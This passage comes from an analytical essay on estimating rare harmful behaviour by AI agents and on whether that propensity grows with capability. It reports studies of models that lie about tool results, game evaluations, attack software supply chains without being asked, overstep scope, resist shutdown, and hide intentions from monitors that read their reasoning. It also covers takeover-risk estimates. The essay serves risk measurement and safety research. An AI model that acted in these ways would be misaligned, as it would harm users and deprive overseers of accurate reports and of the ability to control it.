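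The correction fails if the original model can give a harmful answer that the unsafe version never gives. Angell and colleagues guard against this by blending some of the original model into the unsafe one. But the estimate will still usually be too low if the unsafe version rarely produces a kind of harm that makes up much of the original's harmful output, because most samples will not include it.

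One study tested five fairly small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. Across 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A 1 in 10,000 chance of harm per answer is enough to give a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer in 10,000, so the 74% figure doesn't necessarily mean that the model's safety training collapsed. The result shows that many requests have at least a small chance of getting a harmful answer, but we can infer little from it about how often a user who asks once would get help.

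Importance sampling matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It needed only about 500 samples to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The researchers checked the method against 10,000 direct samples, so they could not confirm much smaller estimates, such as the 5 in a trillion they report for the model Phi-4 on one request.

The wording of a request mattered a great deal. Another model reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. On a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's elicitation probability was about 1 in a million for the original wording and 19% for the most harmful rewording. An evaluator who measured only the original, however precisely, would not have learned how the model responds when people ask for the same thing in other words.

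Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. They appear to have split the rewordings at random, so both groups would have included versions of most requests, making the task easier than predicting behaviour on new subjects. The method needs access to a model's weights, and they have not tried it on models that reason at length or on conversations with several turns.

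Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, without using an unsafe version. They pause at intervals to shift their effort towards the partly written answers that seem most likely to end in the rare behaviour. In schemes of this kind, when the evaluator copies a partial answer, the copies share its weight, so the total probability stays correct. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies a related idea to a model's activations. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates on the questions a model tends to get wrong and then corrects for that choice. The paper reports standard errors of about 1% of the failure rate where a model fails between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 times.

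### Reaching a rare event in steps

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model wastes computing power by writing an extremely long or repetitive answer. The method requires only the model's prompts and answers.

They begin with 1,000 random prompts and keep the tenth that produce the longest answers. They vary those prompts to make a new set of 1,000 that all pass the same length, and again keep the top tenth. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the length to beat rose from 878 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 1,719 and then 8,118. About a third of the final set reached the target of 20,000. The chain rule then gives

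0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 prompts. The same number of independent prompts would have produced about one such answer, which is too few for a useful estimate. People who build an estimate from stages usually have to guess the later conditional probabilities. Eshra and colleagues measure theirs, and in the four cases where they also sampled directly, their average estimates fell within the direct method's 95% intervals.

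The 1 in 3,000 figure is for prompts of 40 tokens picked by a random process from another model's vocabulary, not for prompts from ordinary users. Changing that other model altered some estimates by up to a factor of 100, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading any of the estimates as rates in real use.

The method also relies on length increasing by degrees, whereas a database is either deleted or not. To apply it to the database agent, an assessor would need a measure of how close the agent came to deleting the database, such as whether it searched for a token, found one or drafted the command.

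### Replaying real conversations

An AI developer can draw more representative prompts from its users' past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a recent conversation with the current model, remove identifying details, cut it off after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next answer. Another model then checks the answer for misbehaviour. If 20 of 100,000 answers contain some fault, the researchers forecast a rate of 20 per 100,000 for the new model. After release, they run the same checks on real conversations to test the forecast.

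Researchers studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, of which 11 concern content, such as hate or help with violence, and 9 concern conduct, such as lying about what a tool returned. The sample excludes business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

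In the best-known result, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly more often than OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a test made up of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Over three releases, content categories that both methods covered changed by a factor of at least 1.5 on 13 occasions. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%).

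Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the two methods disagreed in only five of them. The simulation was right in all five, but in three of these the challenging prompts had elicited no extremist content from any model and so predicted no change. The researchers also made their forecasts for two of the three releases after those releases had happened. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

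A much simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was better than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories by the researchers' chosen score, but no better on average (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would have counted as support for the simulation). Some examples, with rates per 100,000 answers, show why.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
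|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation caught the tripling of lies about tools, which the simpler forecast would have missed entirely. But it also predicted that made-up facts would become half as common, when in fact they became more common.

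The simulation had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Williams and colleagues reasonably regard large changes as mattering most for a decision about release. Before release, however, an assessor has only the forecasts and does not know which categories will change that much. Based on the published figures, the simulation's forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's measured rates by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and the true rate moved in the forecast direction in five of them.

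The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had run a search. The true rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how the software samples answers. They estimate that if the simulation had matched the product perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

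The typical error was much smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The researchers registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts publicly, which makes the results easier to trust, although they revised the forecasts after the model's release, before looking at the outcomes. They later corrected two errors in the figures for the simpler methods, and both corrections made the simulation look worse by comparison.

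### Whether the model can tell

Replaying real conversations also reduces evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones.

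These percentages measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not how often GPT-5.2 thought about being tested while it worked. The researchers looked for such thoughts in its written reasoning. GPT-5.2 explicitly mentioned a test of its alignment in 26.8% of runs designed to provoke scheming, 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. It never mentioned one in several coding and mathematics tests, although the copy recognised nearly all of those as tests when asked.

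The simulation therefore largely resolves the worry that a model behaves well only because it has noticed the test. It works best for chat. Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on what their tools return, and developers don't want to let an unreleased model act on live systems as a test.

OpenAI's solution is to have another model simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A third model then compared real and simulated sessions and tried to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

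Records of past sessions help less when the new model does something very different from the old one. This limits their use for estimating rare harm, because an agent that searches for an administrator's token may be behaving very differently from the old model.

Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use public ones. With 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data.

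### Too rare for a million conversations

OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The database agent's rate of one harmful act per 2 million tasks would be a tenth of that limit.

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations has a probability of

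1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095

of including even one. A service that handled a billion conversations would have about 100 of them.

Searching for unknown kinds of misbehaviour is harder still. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misaligned behaviour and found none. The rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1 in 230,000. They claim a weaker bound of 1 in 35,000 because they assumed their search would reliably notice a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten such behaviours.

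They suggest that future versions could oversample the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correct for the bias, as in the importance-sampling papers. This would make better use of a fixed number of conversations, but it would still require some way of identifying which ones are likely to go wrong.

### Situations missing from the sample

Every method in this section estimates behaviour only in the kinds of situation its sample came from. Weighting the sample can correct for a bias that the evaluator introduced and can calculate, but it can't add situations that the sample doesn't contain.

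A new tool creates situations that past conversations don't contain. If none of them involved a tool that could delete a database, replaying a billion of them would not show how the agent would use such a tool. Williams and colleagues caution that their results come from successive models with similar uses, so they are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

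A change in who uses the agent can have a similar effect. Suppose its propensity for some harmful act is 1 in 10 million tasks for existing customers. A new group of customers then arrives with unusual permissions and poor backups, and for them the propensity is 1 in 1,000. If they account for only 0.1% of tasks, the overall rate becomes

0.999 × 0.0000001 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0000011

which is 11 times as high. The agent has not changed at all.

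Ordinary use shifts even without such an event. Williams and colleagues tracked individual models from week to week and found that the rate of misbehaviour in a typical category varied more while one model was in service than it changed between that model and the next. Updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this variation. People who want a model to misbehave also change their prompts when the old ones stop working. Jones and colleagues did not study such changes.

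Sampling also misses misbehaviour that the judge fails to recognise. Several of OpenAI's categories depend on reading a model's reasoning, so a model that learned to leave its intentions out of that reasoning would appear to improve.

When a firm adds a deletion tool to an agent that has completed 10 million clean tasks, none of those tasks used the tool. The firm can first give the tool to a few customers with tested backups and count the clean uses. After 3,000 clean and reasonably independent uses, the upper bound on the rate of harmful behaviour is about 1 in 1,000 for customers like those.

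## Whether propensity changes as capability grows

The firm will eventually replace the model that runs its agent with one that is better at almost everything, but its existing logs cover only the old model's behaviour. An assessor who raises the capability factor in the three-factor formula and leaves propensity unchanged is assuming that the more capable agent is exactly as likely to attempt the harmful act. There are several reasons to doubt that assumption.

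### How ability affects attempts

An agent may leave a database alone because it declines to delete it or because it never notices that it could. For deliberate acts, propensity therefore has two parts:

P(attempt | opportunity) = P(notices | opportunity) × P(attempt | notices)

An agent's attempts at harmful behaviour depend on whether it notices an opportunity and whether it is willing to act on it. Noticing depends heavily on ability. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a simulated company network that AISI had built to resist attack. AISI had accidentally misconfigured a router, which let a model disguise its traffic as coming from inside the network. A weaker agent might never have found that opening. An agent that notices more opportunities will make more attempts, even if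 its willingness stays the same.

More autonomy also raises risk, though mainly through factors other than propensity. Firms give a capable agent more permissions, which creates opportunities for harm, and check its work less often, which lets more attempts succeed.

An agent that understands instructions better makes fewer mistakes. The PocketOS agent, which misread a routine task, might have benefited. Better understanding helps less when an agent understands a rule and breaks it anyway. A more capable agent also gets stuck less often on a given task, so it has fewer occasions to try a forbidden workaround, at least until its owner gives it harder tasks.

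A more capable agent is better at telling a test from real use. If it behaves well when it suspects a test, its measured propensity falls even though its real propensity has not changed.

These effects can pull against each other, as in this invented example:

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an obstacle that a stray token would clear | 5% | 2% |
| Agent notices the token | 10% | 80% |
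| Agent uses the token once it has noticed it | 2% | 1% |
| Attempts per 10,000 tasks | 1 | 1.6 |

The newer agent meets fewer obstacles and is half as willing to use the token, but it makes 60% more attempts. Its propensity is 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, four times the older agent's.

### Greenblatt's argument that risk will rise

In *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt separates the chance that an AI system is misaligned from the damage it could do if it were. He focuses on "egregious" misalignment, in which a system strategically deceives its developers and works against them.

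He expects the chance of this to grow because capable models will probably do more reasoning that nobody can read. Developers would then find it harder to detect bad aims and train them out. He also expects more of the capability gains to come from methods that make misalignment more likely, such as reinforcement learning on long tasks.

His other reasons would apply even if the chance of misalignment never changed. Companies will use capable systems more, give them more access and supervise them less. Such systems will also be better at sabotaging work, escaping control and, at the extreme, taking power from people.

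Greenblatt guesses that the total risk from systems that make AI research three times as fast would be about as bad as a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover. His guess rises to 5% for systems that make it ten times as fast and 25% for systems just able to automate it fully. These figures assume that the developer makes no particular effort against misalignment that is hard to see, and he calls them very uncertain.

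The risk grows by a factor of 100 from the first figure to the last. Suppose the chance of egregious misalignment rises from 5% to 40% over that range (these percentages are invented). That is a factor of 8, so the damage expected from a misaligned system must grow by a factor of 12.5. Someone who thought the chance of misalignment didn't rise at all would still expect the risk to grow by a factor of 12.5. Greenblatt thinks egregious misalignment will probably become plausible well before systems have the ability and access to make the overall risk large, though he is less sure of this if models keep reasoning in readable text.

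There is some evidence for his premise about hidden reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. But OpenAI also judges Astra to be better aligned than Sol, which one would not expect from the first part of the argument.

### The view that training works better on capable models

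Good behaviour may be partly a skill. If so, a more capable model should learn it more easily, as it does other skills, and its propensity for harm should fall as its capability grows.

Some early support came from MASK, a benchmark of lying under pressure. Each model answers a question twice, first in a neutral setting meant to reveal what it believes, then in a situation that gives it a reason to say something else. The model has lied if its second answer contradicts that belief. An informal comparison correlated models' rates of not lying with their scores on three tests of ability. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship.

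| Test of ability | All models | Without Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (text questions only) | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| LiveBench | 0.47 | 0.59 |

The more encouraging column, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.59 across 22 to 25 data points, leaves out Gemini 2.5 Pro, a capable model that lied unusually often. The theory has to account for models like this, and dropping one after seeing the results makes the pattern look stronger than it is. Even without it, the 95% interval for Humanity's Last Exam includes zero (−0.05 to 0.65). Leaving out Gemini 2.5 Pro also removed two or three data points from each correlation, so it must have been entered more than once. If other models were too, the column covers fewer distinct models than data points.

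MASK's honesty measure has problems. It penalises only lies, so models that dodge the question score well, as do models too confused to hold a consistent belief. The MASK paper concludes that honesty does not correlate with general capability.

Petrova and Burden (2026) provide broader evidence for the optimistic view in *Pressure Reveals Character*. They tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 kinds of behaviour, including deception, resistance to shutdown and long-term sabotage. Many scenarios run over several turns, with a simulated user who pushes harder if the model begins to give way. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as a pass. On 50 of the scenarios, its grades correlated with those of human raters at 0.84.

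Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, passing 90.0% of the scenarios, and Mistral Large 3 did worst, passing 42.8%. Models that did well on one kind of behaviour usually did well on the others, and a single underlying factor accounted for 60% of the variation. Among the 19 models with a score on a general capability index, that score had a correlation of 0.72 with the factor. The 95% interval is wide, from about 0.40 to 0.88, because there are so few models.

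Self-preservation was the one behaviour that did not fit the common factor, with a weight of −0.11. A weight this close to zero, from 24 models, is weak evidence of a relationship in either direction. Petrova and Burden take it to mean that well-behaved models are less inclined to preserve themselves, but a high score in their grading means good conduct, so a negative weight would suggest that these models are more inclined to do so.

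Comparing models from the same family removes many of the differences between developers, and the pattern becomes much less clear.

| Family | Smaller model | Pass rate | Larger model | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 14B | 52.7% | 235B | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.0 | Flash | 63.8% | Pro | 70.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Flash | 61.1% | Pro | 62.4% |
| Claude 4.5 | Sonnet | 90.0% | Opus | 89.9% |
| Mistral | Small 3.2 | 44.6% | Large 3 | 42.8% |

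Within these families, the larger model does between 1.8 points worse and 12.9 points better than the smaller one, while the gap between the best and worst developers is 47 points. A model's developer is therefore a better guide to its behaviour than its size. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the pass rates do not describe current models.

### Toxic proactivity

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a more pessimistic conclusion about ability in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*. They call it "toxic proactivity" when an agent breaks ethical rules to stay useful, either to keep itself running or out of loyalty to the person it serves. In one scenario, an agent can hide an attack by withholding a security report.

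Researchers wrote 16 scenarios in coding, healthcare, cybersecurity and finance and ran each 25 times on ten models. The agent chooses from six tools, three acceptable and three harmful. One acceptable tool and one harmful tool end the task, and the misalignment rate is the share of runs that end with the harmful one.

The rates ranged from 22.37% to 98.23% (Gemini 3 Flash), and eight of the ten models were above 65%. DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 models were above 85%, and the GPT-5 models did best.

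An agent that picked tools at random would end with the harmful one about half the time, so part of these rates reflects which tools were offered. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the scenarios and simulated the test environment for every model, including itself. If two runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, each model's 400 runs are equivalent to about 31 independent trials, so the true rate behind a measured 22% could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 40%.

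The comparison within the Qwen3 family is the most direct evidence on capability. Moving from 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to 235 billion, and then to a version trained to reason at length, changed how the agents misbehaved but did not reduce the total rate of misbehaviour. Reasoning models planned fewer preliminary harmful steps and went straight to the harmful ending in about 80% of runs. Because the total rate was already above 85%, it could not have risen much, but the lack of any fall is fair evidence against the idea that size or reasoning fixes the problem on its own.

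The agent's circumstances affected the rate more than model size did. In follow-up tests, the rate was 64.1% when the environment firmly rejected harmful actions and 98.7% when it gave only minor warnings. Telling the agent it would be held responsible lowered the rate from 70.3% to 57.6%.

The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that when the two companies tested each other's models in 2025, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved well, while the non-reasoning models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 went along with simulated requests to plan terrorist attacks. Those tests were largely about misuse, where reasoning may help a model recognise a user's intent. In Wang and colleagues' scenarios, the nature of the agent's actions is already clear to it, so reasoning may not help in the same way.

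### Consistent and erratic errors

A rate of misbehaviour does not show whether an agent is pursuing something or just being unreliable. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask which of these becomes more common as models improve. They run a model many times on a task with a known right answer and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. Suppose the right setting for a dial is 0. An agent that always sets it to 3 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias. An agent that sets it to 3 half the time and −3 the other half also has a squared error of 9, but its average setting is 0, so all of its error comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "incoherence". It is 0 for the first agent and 1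 for the second.

One study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on exam questions, coding tasks and safety questions, and also trained small models on an artificial problem. The clearest finding was that the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that was erratic.

Larger models' errors were more consistent on easy tasks, but on hard tasks greater size did not reduce incoherence and sometimes increased it. In the artificial problem, larger models learned the right target faster than they learned to reach it reliably.

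Incoherence can rise while errors fall. If a small model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, its incoherence is 20%. A larger model with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 1 has an incoherence of 50%, although its total error is 2 rather than 10. So the results are weak evidence about whether the rate of harmful acts rises or falls with capability.

Whether failures are erratic or consistent affects how an assessor should treat the failure rate. Erratic failures are closer to independent trials, while consistent ones are more likely to affect many copies of a model at once. Averaging several answers also cancels erratic errors, but this doesn't work for actions such as deleting a firm's database.

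Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Greenblatt's argument is about the pursuit of bad goals, which Hägele and colleagues' method cannot rule out because it needs tasks with a clear right answer. That requirement excludes hidden aims and most open-ended work.

### Two models in the same test

AISI compared Astra and Sol directly by giving each model a hacking exercise and watching for supply-chain attacks, which slip malicious code into software that other people will install. Nobody had asked for these attacks. Other language models simulated everything the agent touched, so no attack reached a real system (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

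According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs and the older Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5, which is older still, completed none, but it faced fewer tests, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Astra still attacked occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

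These are rates of completed attacks, so they depend on both propensity and capability. Astra's rate is 4.6 times Sol's, and a difference in either propensity or capability alone could explain the gap. If both models completed 95% of their attempts, Astra tried in about 31% of runs and Sol in about 7%. If both tried in 30% of runs, Astra completed 97% of its attempts and Sol 21%.

Other tests of the two models' abilities don't settle the matter. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a company that tests AI security, reports average success on single-skill challenges. Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws and Sol 85%. On simulated network attacks the scores were 100% and 94%, and on evading detection 52% and 51%. A difference between 100% and 85% explains a factor of only 1.2 if an attack needs that skill once. But if an attack consists of ten steps and Sol succeeds at each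 with a probability of 85%, it finishes only

0.85^10 ≈ 20%

of its attempts, which would be enough to explain the entire gap. On AISI's hardened network, Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none. A supply-chain attack in a simulation is presumably easier than that, since the simulating model has to be persuaded and no real defence has to be beaten.

AISI reports that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity in general at a higher rate than Sol, including creating fake identities. This suggests that Astra attempted more attacks as well as completing more. But it may have made some of the extra attempts because it noticed a route that Sol missed. Counting every run in which a model considered, began or finished an attack would help. AISI has counted attempts before, in a different set of tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports AISI's finding that every model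 it tested sometimes tried to cheat on hacking evaluations, with a rate of 12.6% for Sol.

Astra's willingness is also hard to judge from its behaviour because it often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. If a person had answered "no", Astra's rate might have been much lower.

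OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite. One test, based on the Hugging Face attack, gives the model a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI says that Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond its permitted scope in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI also ran both models through a simulation of its staff's coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks for Astra, against 73 for Sol. However, Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials, the behaviour that preceded the PocketOS deletion.

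Both sets of results can be right, because they concern different situations. As an illustration, if a flag and a simulated attack were equally bad, and AISI's rates applied to hacking-type tasks and OpenAI's to everything else, Astra would be the safer model overall as long as fewer than about 1 in 320 tasks were of the hacking type. In practice, a completed attack is usually worse than a flag, which would lower this threshold, while the safeguards that AISI switched off would raise it.

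OpenAI had seen the Hugging Face attack before it released Astra, so Astra's result of zero may partly reflect training aimed at that kind of failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as revised six days after the release, cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Comparing models and improving one

Astra differs from Sol in much more than ability. OpenAI says it changed Astra's alignment training throughout, from the initial data to the grading of answers. A comparison of the two models therefore measures the combined effect of those changes and the difference in ability.

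Statisticians distinguish between

P(attempt | the model is highly capable)

and

P(attempt | do(make the model highly capable))

The "do" means intervening to raise capability while leaving everything else alone. The effect of this intervention can differ even in sign from the observed correlation. Hägele and colleagues found that when a model happened to reason for longer than usual on a problem, its errors became much more erratic, but when they gave it a larger reasoning budget, its errors became slightly less erratic. A model may often reason for longer because it is stuck, in which case the length doesn't cause the erratic errors.

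The decision determines which of the two quantities an assessor needs. A firm choosing between Astra and Sol should compare them as they are, since why one behaves better doesn't matter to the firm. A developer deciding whether to make a model larger with the same safety training needs the second quantity, as does a firm that plans to give its current agent better tools.

Most published evidence concerns the correlation between ability and good behaviour, which several things could produce without either affecting the other. Rich developers can pay to improve both. Petrova and Burden found that closed models scored 4.05 out of 5 on average and open ones 3.41, and they suggest that investment in alignment is the likely reason. Newer models also benefit from both newer safety methods and more computing power.

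The same problem can hide a harmful effect. Hospitals give the most treatment to the sickest patients, so treatment can look useless in a simple comparison. Developers may likewise put the most safety work into the models that worry them most. If greater capability triples a model's propensity for harmful behaviour and extra safety training divides it by six, the observed propensity halves. The fall in Astra's flags from 73 to 34 is equally compatible with capability having raised propensity and with capability having lowered it.

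Release decisions also bias the evidence. Eastern Eye reports that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not quite meet the company's standard for staying within scope and telling users accurately what it had done. If developers release only models that pass such a check, released models will look about equally well behaved regardless of how capability affects propensity. Evidence that greater capability makes models more prone to harmful behaviour would be in the withheld models, which outsiders don't get to test.

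Whether models recognise tests matters more with each generation. According to OpenAI, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and showed more signs of recognising tests. It is also more capable. Its typical run on AISI's hardened network took 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

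Ability may have risen while propensity stayed about the same. The blogger disagrees, arguing that tests become more misleading over time, so an unchanged score means that behaviour has got worse. For example, suppose an agent never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If the older model recognises half of its tests and misbehaves in 4% of the rest, it scores 2%. If the newer one recognises 80% and also scores 2%, it misbehaves in 10% of the rest. However, models do not always behave better when they suspect a test, as Gemini 3.1 Pro showed in the sabotage scenario, so an unchanged score doesn't prove that behaviour has got worse.

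### A study that would separate the effects

To measure how added capability affects propensity, a developer would have to add it deliberately. It could train one model design at three sizes, on the same data in the same order, and make three versions of each size, with no safety training, the usual amount and twice the usual amount. The nine models would show whether size changes propensity before any safety training, and whether the same safety training reduces propensity more in a larger model. Greenblatt's argument and the optimistic view imply different answers to the second question.

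Each combination would need several separately trained copies, since training runs can turn out differently by chance. The evaluators should write the test scenarios after training ends and keep them from the people who train the models.

The tests would have to separate noticing, willingness and success:

- In one version, nothing draws attention to the harmful option. In another, the agent reads a neutral description of it first. If the larger model misbehaves more only in the first version, the difference lies in what it notices.
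- The harmful tool is simulated and always works, as in PropensityBench.
- Half of the agents, chosen at random, get tasks of fixed difficulty. The others get tasks adjusted so that every model fails by legitimate means equally often. Comparing the two shows how much good behaviour comes from simply getting stuck less.
- The evaluators vary how realistic the surroundings are and check whether differences between the sizes shrink or grow as the test becomes harder to recognise.

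The number of scenarios needed depends on how rare the behaviour is. About 40 independent scenarios per model would give evaluators an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 6.3% and 29.2%. They would need about 2,300 per model to have the same chance of telling 1% from 2%.

None of the comparisons above comes close to this design. The Qwen3 results are the nearest, because one developer made all the models, but their training may have differed in ways outsiders can't see. Academic researchers could run a small version of the experiment on models they train themselves, though the results might not hold for systems as capable as Astra. Only a few companies could run the experiment at that scale, and they would have to leave some powerful models without safety training and contain them securely.
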